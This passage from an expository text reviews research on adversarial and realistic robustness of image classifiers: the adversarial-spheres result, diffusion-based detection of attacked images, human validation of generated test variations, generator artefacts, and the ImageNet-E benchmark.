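A classifier can have an extremely low test error and still have on-manifold errors near most images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Their dataset consists of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network classifies each point by which sphere it is on.

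After training on 50 million points, their network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving a point in the direction that most increased the network's error and rescaling it to its original radius, so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

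High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be rare yet close to typical points. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Whichever direction we call north, nearly all points lie close to the equator. If a network misclassifies 1% of the sphere, its errors are furthest from the other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. A 1% cap starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104, so a typical point is only about 0.1 from an error. In three dimensions, a 1% cap starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

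Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any classifier. If μ is the error rate and d is the average distance to the nearest error, then approximately

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n

with Φ⁻¹ defined as for the smoothing guarantee. The 20 million test points included 10 million on the inner sphere, so an error rate of 3 in 10 million is about the highest that the result leaves plausible. At that rate, d could be at most 0.22, not much more than the measured 0.18.

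Errors on this dataset are avoidable. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable axes, learned to classify it perfectly when given unlimited data. When trained on one million points, the network got 325 of the axes wrong but still made no mistakes on 20 million random points. The errors in the axes average out at a typical point, but an attack can find points where they add up and the network misclassifies the input.

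The theorem still holds, but its relevance to photographs is doubtful. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. If natural images of one class have only about 20 dimensions, then at an error rate of 1% the theorem allows an average distance to the nearest error of 2.33/√20 = 0.52, or about half the radius. The estimate of 20 may be too low, however.

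Handwritten digits also allow far more robustness than spheres do. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of possible errors that contained 1% of digits, yet the average L2 distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so much greater robustness seems possible without higher accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that sphere geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

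*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a feature that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits robustness only for classifiers that make errors. The sphere experiment still shows that low test error does not guarantee on-manifold robustness.

### Recognising attacked photographs

On the spheres, an adversarial example looks like any other point, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred that no detector could recognise one. Attacked photographs can be detected, though. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) passed attacked and natural photographs through a diffusion model, then trained a detector to tell them apart.

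They turned each image into pure noise using DDIM inversion, in which the diffusion network calculates the noise to add instead of drawing it at random. They then denoised the result to get an imperfect copy of the image. The imperfections differ between natural and attacked images. They trained the detector, a ResNet-50, on these copies. Each experiment used 10,000 natural images and 10,000 attacked ones, with a tenth held back for testing.

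On ImageNet, the detector was right 93.2% of the time when the PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, and 99.8% of the time when the limit was 8/255. Its accuracy was lowest, at 88.9%, for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Pixel attacks on photographs therefore leave a recognisable trace, which fits the view that classifiers fail off the image manifold.

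But a trace does not show how far an image is from the manifold, or that the diffusion model was needed to find the trace. A detector that analyses image frequencies was right 97.1% of the time for AutoAttack on ImageNet, compared with 95.8% for Lorenz and colleagues' detector. Their detector performed poorly on kinds of attack missing from its training data, so it probably learned the marks of particular attacks rather than the edge of the manifold.

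The detector was right 99.9% of the time on a separate set of images that included some from DiffAttack, the Stable Diffusion method of Chen, Chen and colleagues. It was less accurate on almost all the pixel attacks. The detector is more likely to be picking up traces of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder than distance from the manifold, because these realistic pictures seem unlikely to be further off the manifold than nearly all the pixel noise. Passing the natural photographs through the same autoencoder would test this.

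### Sensitivity along and across the manifold

Researchers can measure a classifier's sensitivity separately for changes along the image manifold and changes off it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) did this to explain why the gradients of networks made robust by adversarial training tend to show recognisable parts of the object when displayed as pictures, while those of ordinary networks look like static.

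Their explanation starts with a small amount of Gaussian noise u, with standard deviation σ in every direction. It changes the score by about g·u, and the average of the squared change is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The share of the sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise is therefore

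‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This is also the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. If a network is insensitive to off-manifold noise, its gradient must run along the manifold, where changes to an image look like changes to real objects.

Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder and trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to random steps off the manifold than to steps of the same size along it. Stronger robust training steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same. With very strong training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

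The drop in accuracy makes sense, since even an ideal classifier has to change its prediction when an on-manifold change alters the class. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robust training should not make a network more stable than this ideal. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested was too stable in this way.

These results suggest that moderate training against pixel noise would do little to help classifiers handle realistic variations. Srinivas and colleagues did not test that directly. They made on-manifold changes by taking small random steps in straight lines, and they did not have people label the resulting images. They also measured how much the network's output changed rather than whether its answer became wrong.

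### Does one kind of robustness predict the other?

Few studies measure both kinds of robustness. A good test would run many classifiers with different levels of robust accuracy on the same human-labeled diffusion variations, then compare their ranking on these images with their ranking by robust accuracy. Each available study does only part of this.

The pixel limits suggest that robust accuracy will be a poor guide to accuracy on these variations. At α = 0.9, the flat-manifold calculation puts a CIFAR-10 variation at an L2 distance of about 2 from its original on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The standard L2 limit on the usual scale is 0.5, so robustness within it guarantees nothing about most such variations.

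Reznik and colleagues come closest to comparing rankings. For their 17 additional robust classifiers, they tested whether agreement with people on GAN images correlated with network size, clean accuracy or accuracy under a pixel attack. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. Among the four classifiers they used to make the images, ResNet-101 had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (42.2%) and Swin-L the highest (62.3%). On images made with other classifiers, ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L did.

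This does not rule out a moderate link. With 17 classifiers, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. All 17 also came from the top of a robustness ranking, so they differ less from one another than classifiers in general do. In addition, the images were not small variations of photographs.

Broader comparisons with people give similar results. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares networks' robust accuracy with their scores on tests of how human-like they are. Scores on the behavioural tests often correlated negatively with robust accuracy under medium and strong pixel attacks.

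Adversarially trained networks also remain vulnerable to changes that pixel limits do not cover. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) includes results for two older attacks that alter an image's colours. One adversarially trained vision transformer mislabelled 8.4% of unaltered images, but 20.6% after one attack and 38.9% after the other, although both had targeted a different network. We cannot tell whether adversarial training helped without the same figures for a matching network trained normally.

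Niazi and colleagues measured both kinds of stability on the same networks. One network labels each pixel of a portrait as hair, skin or another part of the face. At noise setting 0.5, its labels were correct and guaranteed for 84.3% of pixels with noise shaped by neighbouring images, compared with 26.9% with equal noise in every direction. But as with the smile detector, the shaped noise is weaker at the same setting. When noise was added to one image's internal features at setting 1, the shaped noise moved them by 5.15 and the equal noise by 90.27. Further tests with noise of matched size suggested that restricting it to the neighbours' directions still helped. The study shows that the direction of the noise matters for a given network, but not whether a network that resists one kind of noise better than other networks also resists the other kind better.

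The evidence is clearer in the reverse direction. A classifier can do well on realistic variations and still have no resistance to crafted pixel noise. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 kept an accuracy of 86% to 91% after low-noise passes, but Salvatore and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 0% for a network of the same design. Stutz and colleagues also found that more training data reduced on-manifold errors but gave normally trained networks little extra protection against pixel attacks.

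Adversarial training may connect robustness on and off the image manifold. Stutz and colleagues found that, with this training, resistance to pixel noise improved as test error fell. Current methods use this by adding millions of images from a diffusion model to the training data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also trained the classifier so that its internal features on attacked images resembled those of a diffusion model. This raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Knowledge of natural images can therefore help a classifier resist pixel noise. Huang and colleagues did not test robustness to anything else, so it is unknown whether their classifiers also handle realistic variations better.

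Theory gives no general rule either. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses data with a misleading correlation, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. Whether adversarial training makes a classifier worse when that correlation changes depends on how easily the features separate the classes. The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift may therefore differ between datasets.

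## When the answer changes, is the classifier at fault?

A changed answer counts against a classifier only if a person would give both images the same label and the classifier could make the same mistake on a real photograph. Sometimes the variation shows a different object or contains a generator artefact, a trace that natural images lack. A test can also make a classifier look more reliable than it is, because the generator may never produce the images on which the classifier fails.

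### The label may have changed

A diffusion pass near the noise level at which photographs change class can replace the whole object. At lower levels, it may produce an ambiguous picture, such as a dog that half of viewers would call a wolf. A classifier that changes its answer on either picture has not clearly made a mistake. Testers can control for this by asking people what they see, but the result depends on how the testers ask.

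In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) recruited 220 people online to judge the output of five programs that alter images until a classifier's answer changes. Two people judged each image, either choosing the class it showed from a list or answering that it showed none of them. Each survey also contained one image with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted a survey only if the person got that image right.

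The program Sinvad started from photographs of the house number 5 and changed their codes in a generator. For 74 of its 100 images, the two raters agreed on whether the image showed a house number at all, and for 67 they agreed that it did. All 67 had counted as classifier failures, but only 9% of them still showed a 5, so the classifier was usually right to change its answer.

Testers therefore need to check separately whether an image is realistic and whether it keeps its original label. A convincing photograph of a wolf is realistic, but the label has changed if the original showed a dog. A crudely edited picture of a dog may look fake but still show a dog. Riccio and Tonella also distinguish realism from validity. They consider an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's list. The wolf picture is valid for an animal classifier, so checking validity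 alone would not catch the label change.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey with 364 people and included a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated an image of a given class, then searched for small changes to the diffusion model's starting noise that made a classifier give a wrong answer. The table shows how participants judged the images from the search with smaller steps.

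| Images | Classifier "errors" found | Valid | Valid with label kept | Share of "errors" with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

Almost all the teddy bear images were valid, but only about half of the valid ones still showed a teddy bear. The text prompt named the class throughout, so naming the class in the prompt does not guarantee that an image keeps its label. Larger search steps did not consistently make images more likely to lose their label.

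These rates probably overstate how often random variations change the label, because a search for wrong answers also tends to select pictures that really show something else. The starting images also came from the generator, and the only evidence for their labels was the prompt and the classifier's output, so some labels may have been wrong from the start. In another project, a generator sometimes produced a bull when the prompt was for a bullfrog.

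### How to run the human check

Both surveys excluded images on which the two raters disagreed about validity. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many ambiguous images, which a tester should count as a separate result. In the first survey, the raters disagreed about 24% to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the program.

Two raters are also too few to recognise an ambiguous picture. If people are evenly split between "dog" and "wolf", two raters will both answer "dog" a quarter of the time, while five will all do so only 3% of the time. But requiring five raters to agree discards more good images. If 95% of people would call a picture a dog, two raters will agree on "dog" 90% of the time, but five will do so only 77% of the time.

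The survey should include unaltered originals, since people do not always agree with a dataset's labels. If raters give the recorded label to 95% of originals and 91% of variations, only about 4 of the 9 percentage points of disagreement on variations come from the generator. Originals and variations should also stay on screen equally long, because a rater who sees a bird for half a second may miss a changed beak that a longer look would reveal.

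Some studies instead ask people which of two pictures has been altered. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, fine-tuned a diffusion model on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and steered it towards images that ResNet-50 would misclassify. Annotators saw each photograph next to its altered version and chose the wrong picture as the altered one in 25.4% to 31.2% of pairs. Guessing every time would give an error rate of 50%. If people guess only when they cannot see a difference, they actually detected the alteration in 38% to 49% of pairs.

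Asking people which of two pictures was altered can help find visible traces of the generator, but it can't show whether a classifier is wrong to change its answer. A comparison method that changes colours fooled people in only 2.6% of pairs, but its pictures may still have kept their labels, because a person can easily spot that a green hamster was altered and still call it a hamster. If a flawless wolf replaced a dog, everyone could be fooled about which picture was the original, even though the correct label had changed.

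For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the strength of every attack until about 90% of the altered images still showed the original digit, then compared how often the attacks misled classifiers. This makes the comparison fairer, because an attack can't get a higher success rate simply by turning more digits into other digits.

### Rejection rates with a current image editor

Better generators still require human checks. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2, a recent image editor, to make pairs of pictures that differ in one feature. They changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, or removed one kind of object from an everyday scene. They then used a ResNet-50 network to check whether its predictions for both pictures matched the intended change.

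Human reviewers rejected 36.1% of the 2,504 scene pairs that passed this automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. A tester who relied on the check could have blamed a classifier for reporting an umbrella that was still in the picture.

The network's automatic check was only slightly informative. In a blind review of 150 pairs that had passed and 150 that had failed, people rejected 32.7% of the first group and 41.3% of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for birds, but people still rejected 10.7% of the edits that had passed, compared with 20.7% of those that had failed.

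People's standards vary too. In the main review of the birds, the reviewers removed 8% of the pairs that had failed the automatic check (130 of about 1,650). In the blind review, they rejected 20.7% of such pairs. Because the rejection rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, testers should publish it with the reviewers' instructions and the level of agreement between them.

### The classifier may react to generator artefacts

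Even when people agree that a variation still shows the same dog, the classifier may change its answer because of an artifact left by the diffusion model, such as a faint grid or an unusually smooth texture. The classifier is then sensitive to something people ignore. But if no photograph contains the artifact, the changed answer does not predict an error on photographs.

In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) used three current generators to make 512 × 512 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. They tested 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and all of them scored lower on the generated test images than on the real ones, by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points.

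In Khan and colleagues' results, training history seems to matter at least as much as network design, which they emphasise. The seven networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 lost 7.4 to 9.1 points. Of the ten first trained on a larger set of photographs, nine lost 4.3 points or less. The gap appears even between networks of similar design. ResNet-50, trained directly, lost 8.9 points, while ResNet-152, with the extra training, lost 2.1. A classifier trained on few kinds of photograph may be especially likely to give a different answer for reasons that have little to do with the intended change.

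These losses could come from artefacts, but also from the prompts, some of which asked for partly hidden or cropped subjects that would be harder to classify even in photographs. Still, networks can detect differences between generated pictures and photographs. When trained to tell the two apart, the same 17 networks were 97% to 99.9% accurate. Accuracy was 79% to 96% on pictures from a fourth generator that they had not seen, so part of what they had learned was specific to the first three. Some of the detectable differences may be in composition rather than artefacts, since the prompts always asked for a single main subject in sharp focus.

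Training the classifier on generated pictures is a risky way to remove the problem, because the tester would then be examining a different classifier, which may be much worse on real photographs. When Khan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 this way, its accuracy on generated pictures rose to 98.7%, but its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 93.7% to 52.0%.

The edited pairs of Klotz and colleagues are closer to a test of variations because each starts from a photograph. They scored their checking networks with F1, which combines the share of reported features that are correct with the share of true features that the network finds, and has a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.63 on original images to 0.42 on edited ones for scenes, and from 0.58 to 0.42 for birds. Each edit was supposed to change only one feature, so the intended changes alone can hardly explain such large drops.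 Failed edits, unintended changes and artefacts may each explain part of them.

A tester can separate these causes with a sham pass, which sends a photograph through the generator without trying to change its content. The round-trip control does this for a latent model's autoencoder, and DDIM inversion followed by denoising does it for the diffusion network. If the classifier's answer changes on 2% of sham images and 10% of variations, traces that the generator leaves in both can account for only about 2 of the 10 percentage points.

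A sham pass misses artefacts that appear only when the generator invents new detail. A second generator with a different design can help detect these. If a softer mane changes the classifier's answer with both generators, an artefact of one generator is unlikely to be the cause. These controls matter most after a deliberate search because, as Kassis and colleagues found, an attacker's gradients can change how the generator itself behaves.

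### The generator may avoid unusual images

A classifier may classify ordinary photographs of dogs well but fail on a dog in an odd pose or strange light. A test that starts from ordinary images, or drifts towards them, will rarely find such failures.

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, measured how seldom a diffusion model draws unusual pictures. They described each image x by a list f(x) of k features from a classifier and gave it a hardness score:

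H = ½·[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) + ln det Σ + k·ln 2π]

Here μ is the average feature list for the image's class, and Σ is the covariance of the features within that class. The score is high if the image is unlike most others of its class. On one graphics processor, collecting 5,000 ImageNet-type images by ordinary sampling took 2.0 days for scores between 200 and 240, but 16.8 days for scores between 280 and 320. The model therefore generates images in the higher range only about one-eighth as often.

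Unusual pictures are rare among the generated ones, but this is not necessarily a fault, because they are rare among real photographs too. The scores of the generated pictures had nearly the same distribution as those of real ones. But even with an exact model, variations of an unusual image tend to move towards common images. In the toy dataset on a line, for example, a pass at α = 0.9 gives a point at 2.5 a 28% chance of ending at 2.0 or below, which is closer to the common points, and only a 4% chance of ending at 3.0 or above.

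Real diffusion models also approximate the data poorly in sparse regions, because few training images fall there. When Sehwag and colleagues steered the sampling strongly towards unusual images, image quality fell, and they had to add a second network to push the samples back towards realistic images. A variation of an unusual photograph may therefore be more likely both to lose what made the photograph unusual and to contain an artefact.

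This drift can be hard to notice in the overall flip rate. Suppose 5% of photographs are unusual, and a classifier flips on 20% of faithful variations of them, compared with 1% for the rest. The overall rate is 1.95%. If half the variations of unusual photographs turn into ordinary pictures, on which the classifier flips 1% of the time, the measured rate for the unusual group falls from 20% to 10.5%, but the overall rate falls only to about 1.5%.

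A tester can deliberately include extra unusual photographs and report their flip rate separately. Comparing the hardness scores of originals and variations shows how strongly the variations drift toward common images, and using less noise reduces this drift. Because of detailed balance, an exact model should not lower the average score of a random sample of photographs, so if the average falls, the model favours common images more than it should.

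The hardness score has its own bias because it is computed from a classifier's features. Sehwag and colleagues warn that classifiers rely too heavily on texture and background, so just removing the background can change the score a lot. People should look at some of the images that the score ranks as unusual.

### The generator and the classifier may share a blind spot

If the classifier and the generator were trained on the same photographs, there may be kinds of picture that neither was trained on. Suppose 2% of the photographs a classifier receives in use show cows on beaches, and it misclassifies half of them, which adds one percentage point to its error rate. If the generator was trained on no such photographs and never produces one, the test will miss all of these errors.

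Generators commonly share training data with the classifier they are used to test. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned every generator on data from the classifier's own training set to make the comparison between generators fair. Stable Diffusion had learned from other pictures before the fine-tuning, so its training data only partly overlapped with the classifier's. The team also kept the generators' codes within the range observed for each model, which prevented unrealistic pictures but limited how unusual a test image could be.

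Automatic filters can have the same blind spot. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that reject any image that a variational autoencoder, trained on the classifier's training images, reconstructs poorly. All the digits in the training set have a black background, but one program made digits with partly grey backgrounds. People judged 81% of these digits valid, not counting images on which they disagreed, while each filter accepted only 35%. A tester using such a filter would discard images that show whether the classifier depends on a black background.

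On ImageNet, the filters made the opposite mistake and accepted every image, including some generated by Sinvad that people saw as meaningless mixtures of parts. Across all the tests, the filters' decisions matched people's 78% of the time. Neither filter checks whether the label has stayed the same.

Shared data can also hide failures through memorisation. If the generator returns near copies of training photographs, the classifier may already have learned their labels, which would make the flip rate too low. Sehwag and colleagues looked for copies among 50,000 of their generated pictures. The average distance to the nearest training photograph, measured in a network's features, was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real photographs outside the training set. This is weak evidence against copying, because they had steered the pictures towards sparse regions, where neighbours are far apart anyway.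 More convincingly, they inspected the 500 closest pairs by eye and found shared shapes and textures but no copies.

The most direct control is to start from photographs from a new source, such as a different country or camera. The tester can also repeat the test with a generator trained on different data. Neither step guarantees that the generator can produce every relevant kind of image, so the tester should also measure the classifier's errors on newly collected photographs. This can reveal failures on kinds of images that never appeared among the variations.

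### ImageNet-E as a worked example

All four problems arise in an early benchmark of diffusion-based edits. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how classifiers respond when an object's background, size, position or direction changes. They started with a photograph and a mask marking the object, then used a diffusion model to remove the object and fill the gap with plausible background. Next, they added noise to the object and the background and used the mask to combine them during denoising, so that the two parts fit together. An extra guidance term could make the background simpler or busier. To change the object's size, position or direction, they shrank, moved or rotated it before adding noise.

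The main set contains 4,352 photographs of 373 animal classes, each with 11 kinds of edit. The table shows accuracy on the original photographs and how many percentage points it falls after some of the edits. The "No edit" column shows results for a setting that appears to invert and rebuild the image without changing it.

| Network | Original accuracy | No edit | Simpler background | Busier background | Animal fills 5% of image |
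|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 82.0% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained to use shape | 91.6% | 2.2 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 24.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 |

On a larger version with 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, Li and colleagues report average losses across seven networks of 12.22 points for background changes and 22.21 points when the object fills 5% of the image. Averaging the individual results for larger networks of the same seven designs gives losses of 10.57 and 20.42 points, so the larger networks were only slightly more stable.

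To understand the failures, Li and colleagues chose images that a network had classified correctly before the edit but not after it, and used heat maps to highlight the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction. The ordinary ResNet-50 often failed to focus on the animal, especially when it was small. After one background edit, its prediction changed from "night snake" to "spider web", and the heat map highlighted the busy new background. The network trained to use shape did focus on a small sea urchin but classified it as an acorn. The researchers suggest that it did not use the texture that would have distinguished the two.

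These cases suggest that the classifiers were often at fault, but heat maps do not show what a person would see, so someone still has to check that the new background contains nothing like a spider's web. The mask protects the label to some extent, because the animal comes from the photograph. Size is a harder case, because 5% of a 224 × 224 image is only about 2,500 pixels, or a 50 × 50 square. A person can usually recognise a bird at that size but may not be able to name its species, as many ImageNet labels require. Part of the 21.3-point loss may therefore come from pictures that have become ambiguous.

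Artefacts shared with the "No edit" images explain little of the loss, since those images lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.1 points across 14 ordinary networks. Li and colleagues also tried batch-norm adaptation, which replaces a network's stored averages of its activations with averages from the test images. It usually helps when test images differ from the training data in a consistent way, such as added blur. On ImageNet-E it changed ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A strong artefact common to all the images is therefore unlikely, but this test would not reveal artefacts that differ from picture to picture.

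The benchmark's main set contains only animals, partly because the diffusion model drew people badly. The larger version includes many more classes and gave similar losses, which suggests the result is not limited to animals, though the edits may be worse for the added subjects.

For one set of backgrounds, the researchers used an existing classifier's errors to steer the diffusion model. ResNet-50 lost 29.9 points on these, more than twice as many as on the ordinary busy backgrounds. The steering finds weaknesses that ResNet-50 shares with the existing classifier, so it may miss failures specific to ResNet-50. It may also put a recognisable object of another class into the background, which would make the label ambiguous.

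The table also bears on whether resistance to pixel noise carries over to realistic changes. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, the adversarially trained one lost less accuracy on unedited images and simpler backgrounds, about the same on busier backgrounds, and more when the animal was small. For these two networks, at least, training on pixel noise did not consistently protect against realistic changes.

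### What later benchmarks changed

In *ImageNet-D* (2024), Zhang, Pan and colleagues used diffusion models to create new pictures with more varied backgrounds and other attributes, instead of editing a fixed set of photographs. Accuracy fell by up to 60% for models including CLIP and MiniGPT-4, a model that can answer questions about pictures. Because the researchers deliberately looked for hard images, this figure does not estimate how often the models fail on ordinary variations.

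*Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024) tests segmentation models, which label every pixel, on edited real photographs. The edits change attributes such as colour, material and pattern but keep the outlines in place, so the original pixel labels still apply unless the new material or pattern turns the object into something else.

The newest sets address two of the other problems. Khan and colleagues used several generators, so it is possible to check whether a result depends on a particular one. Klotz and colleagues manually reviewed every scene they kept. They generated 9,000 pairs and reviewed nearly 4,000 of them to get 2,534 usable ones.
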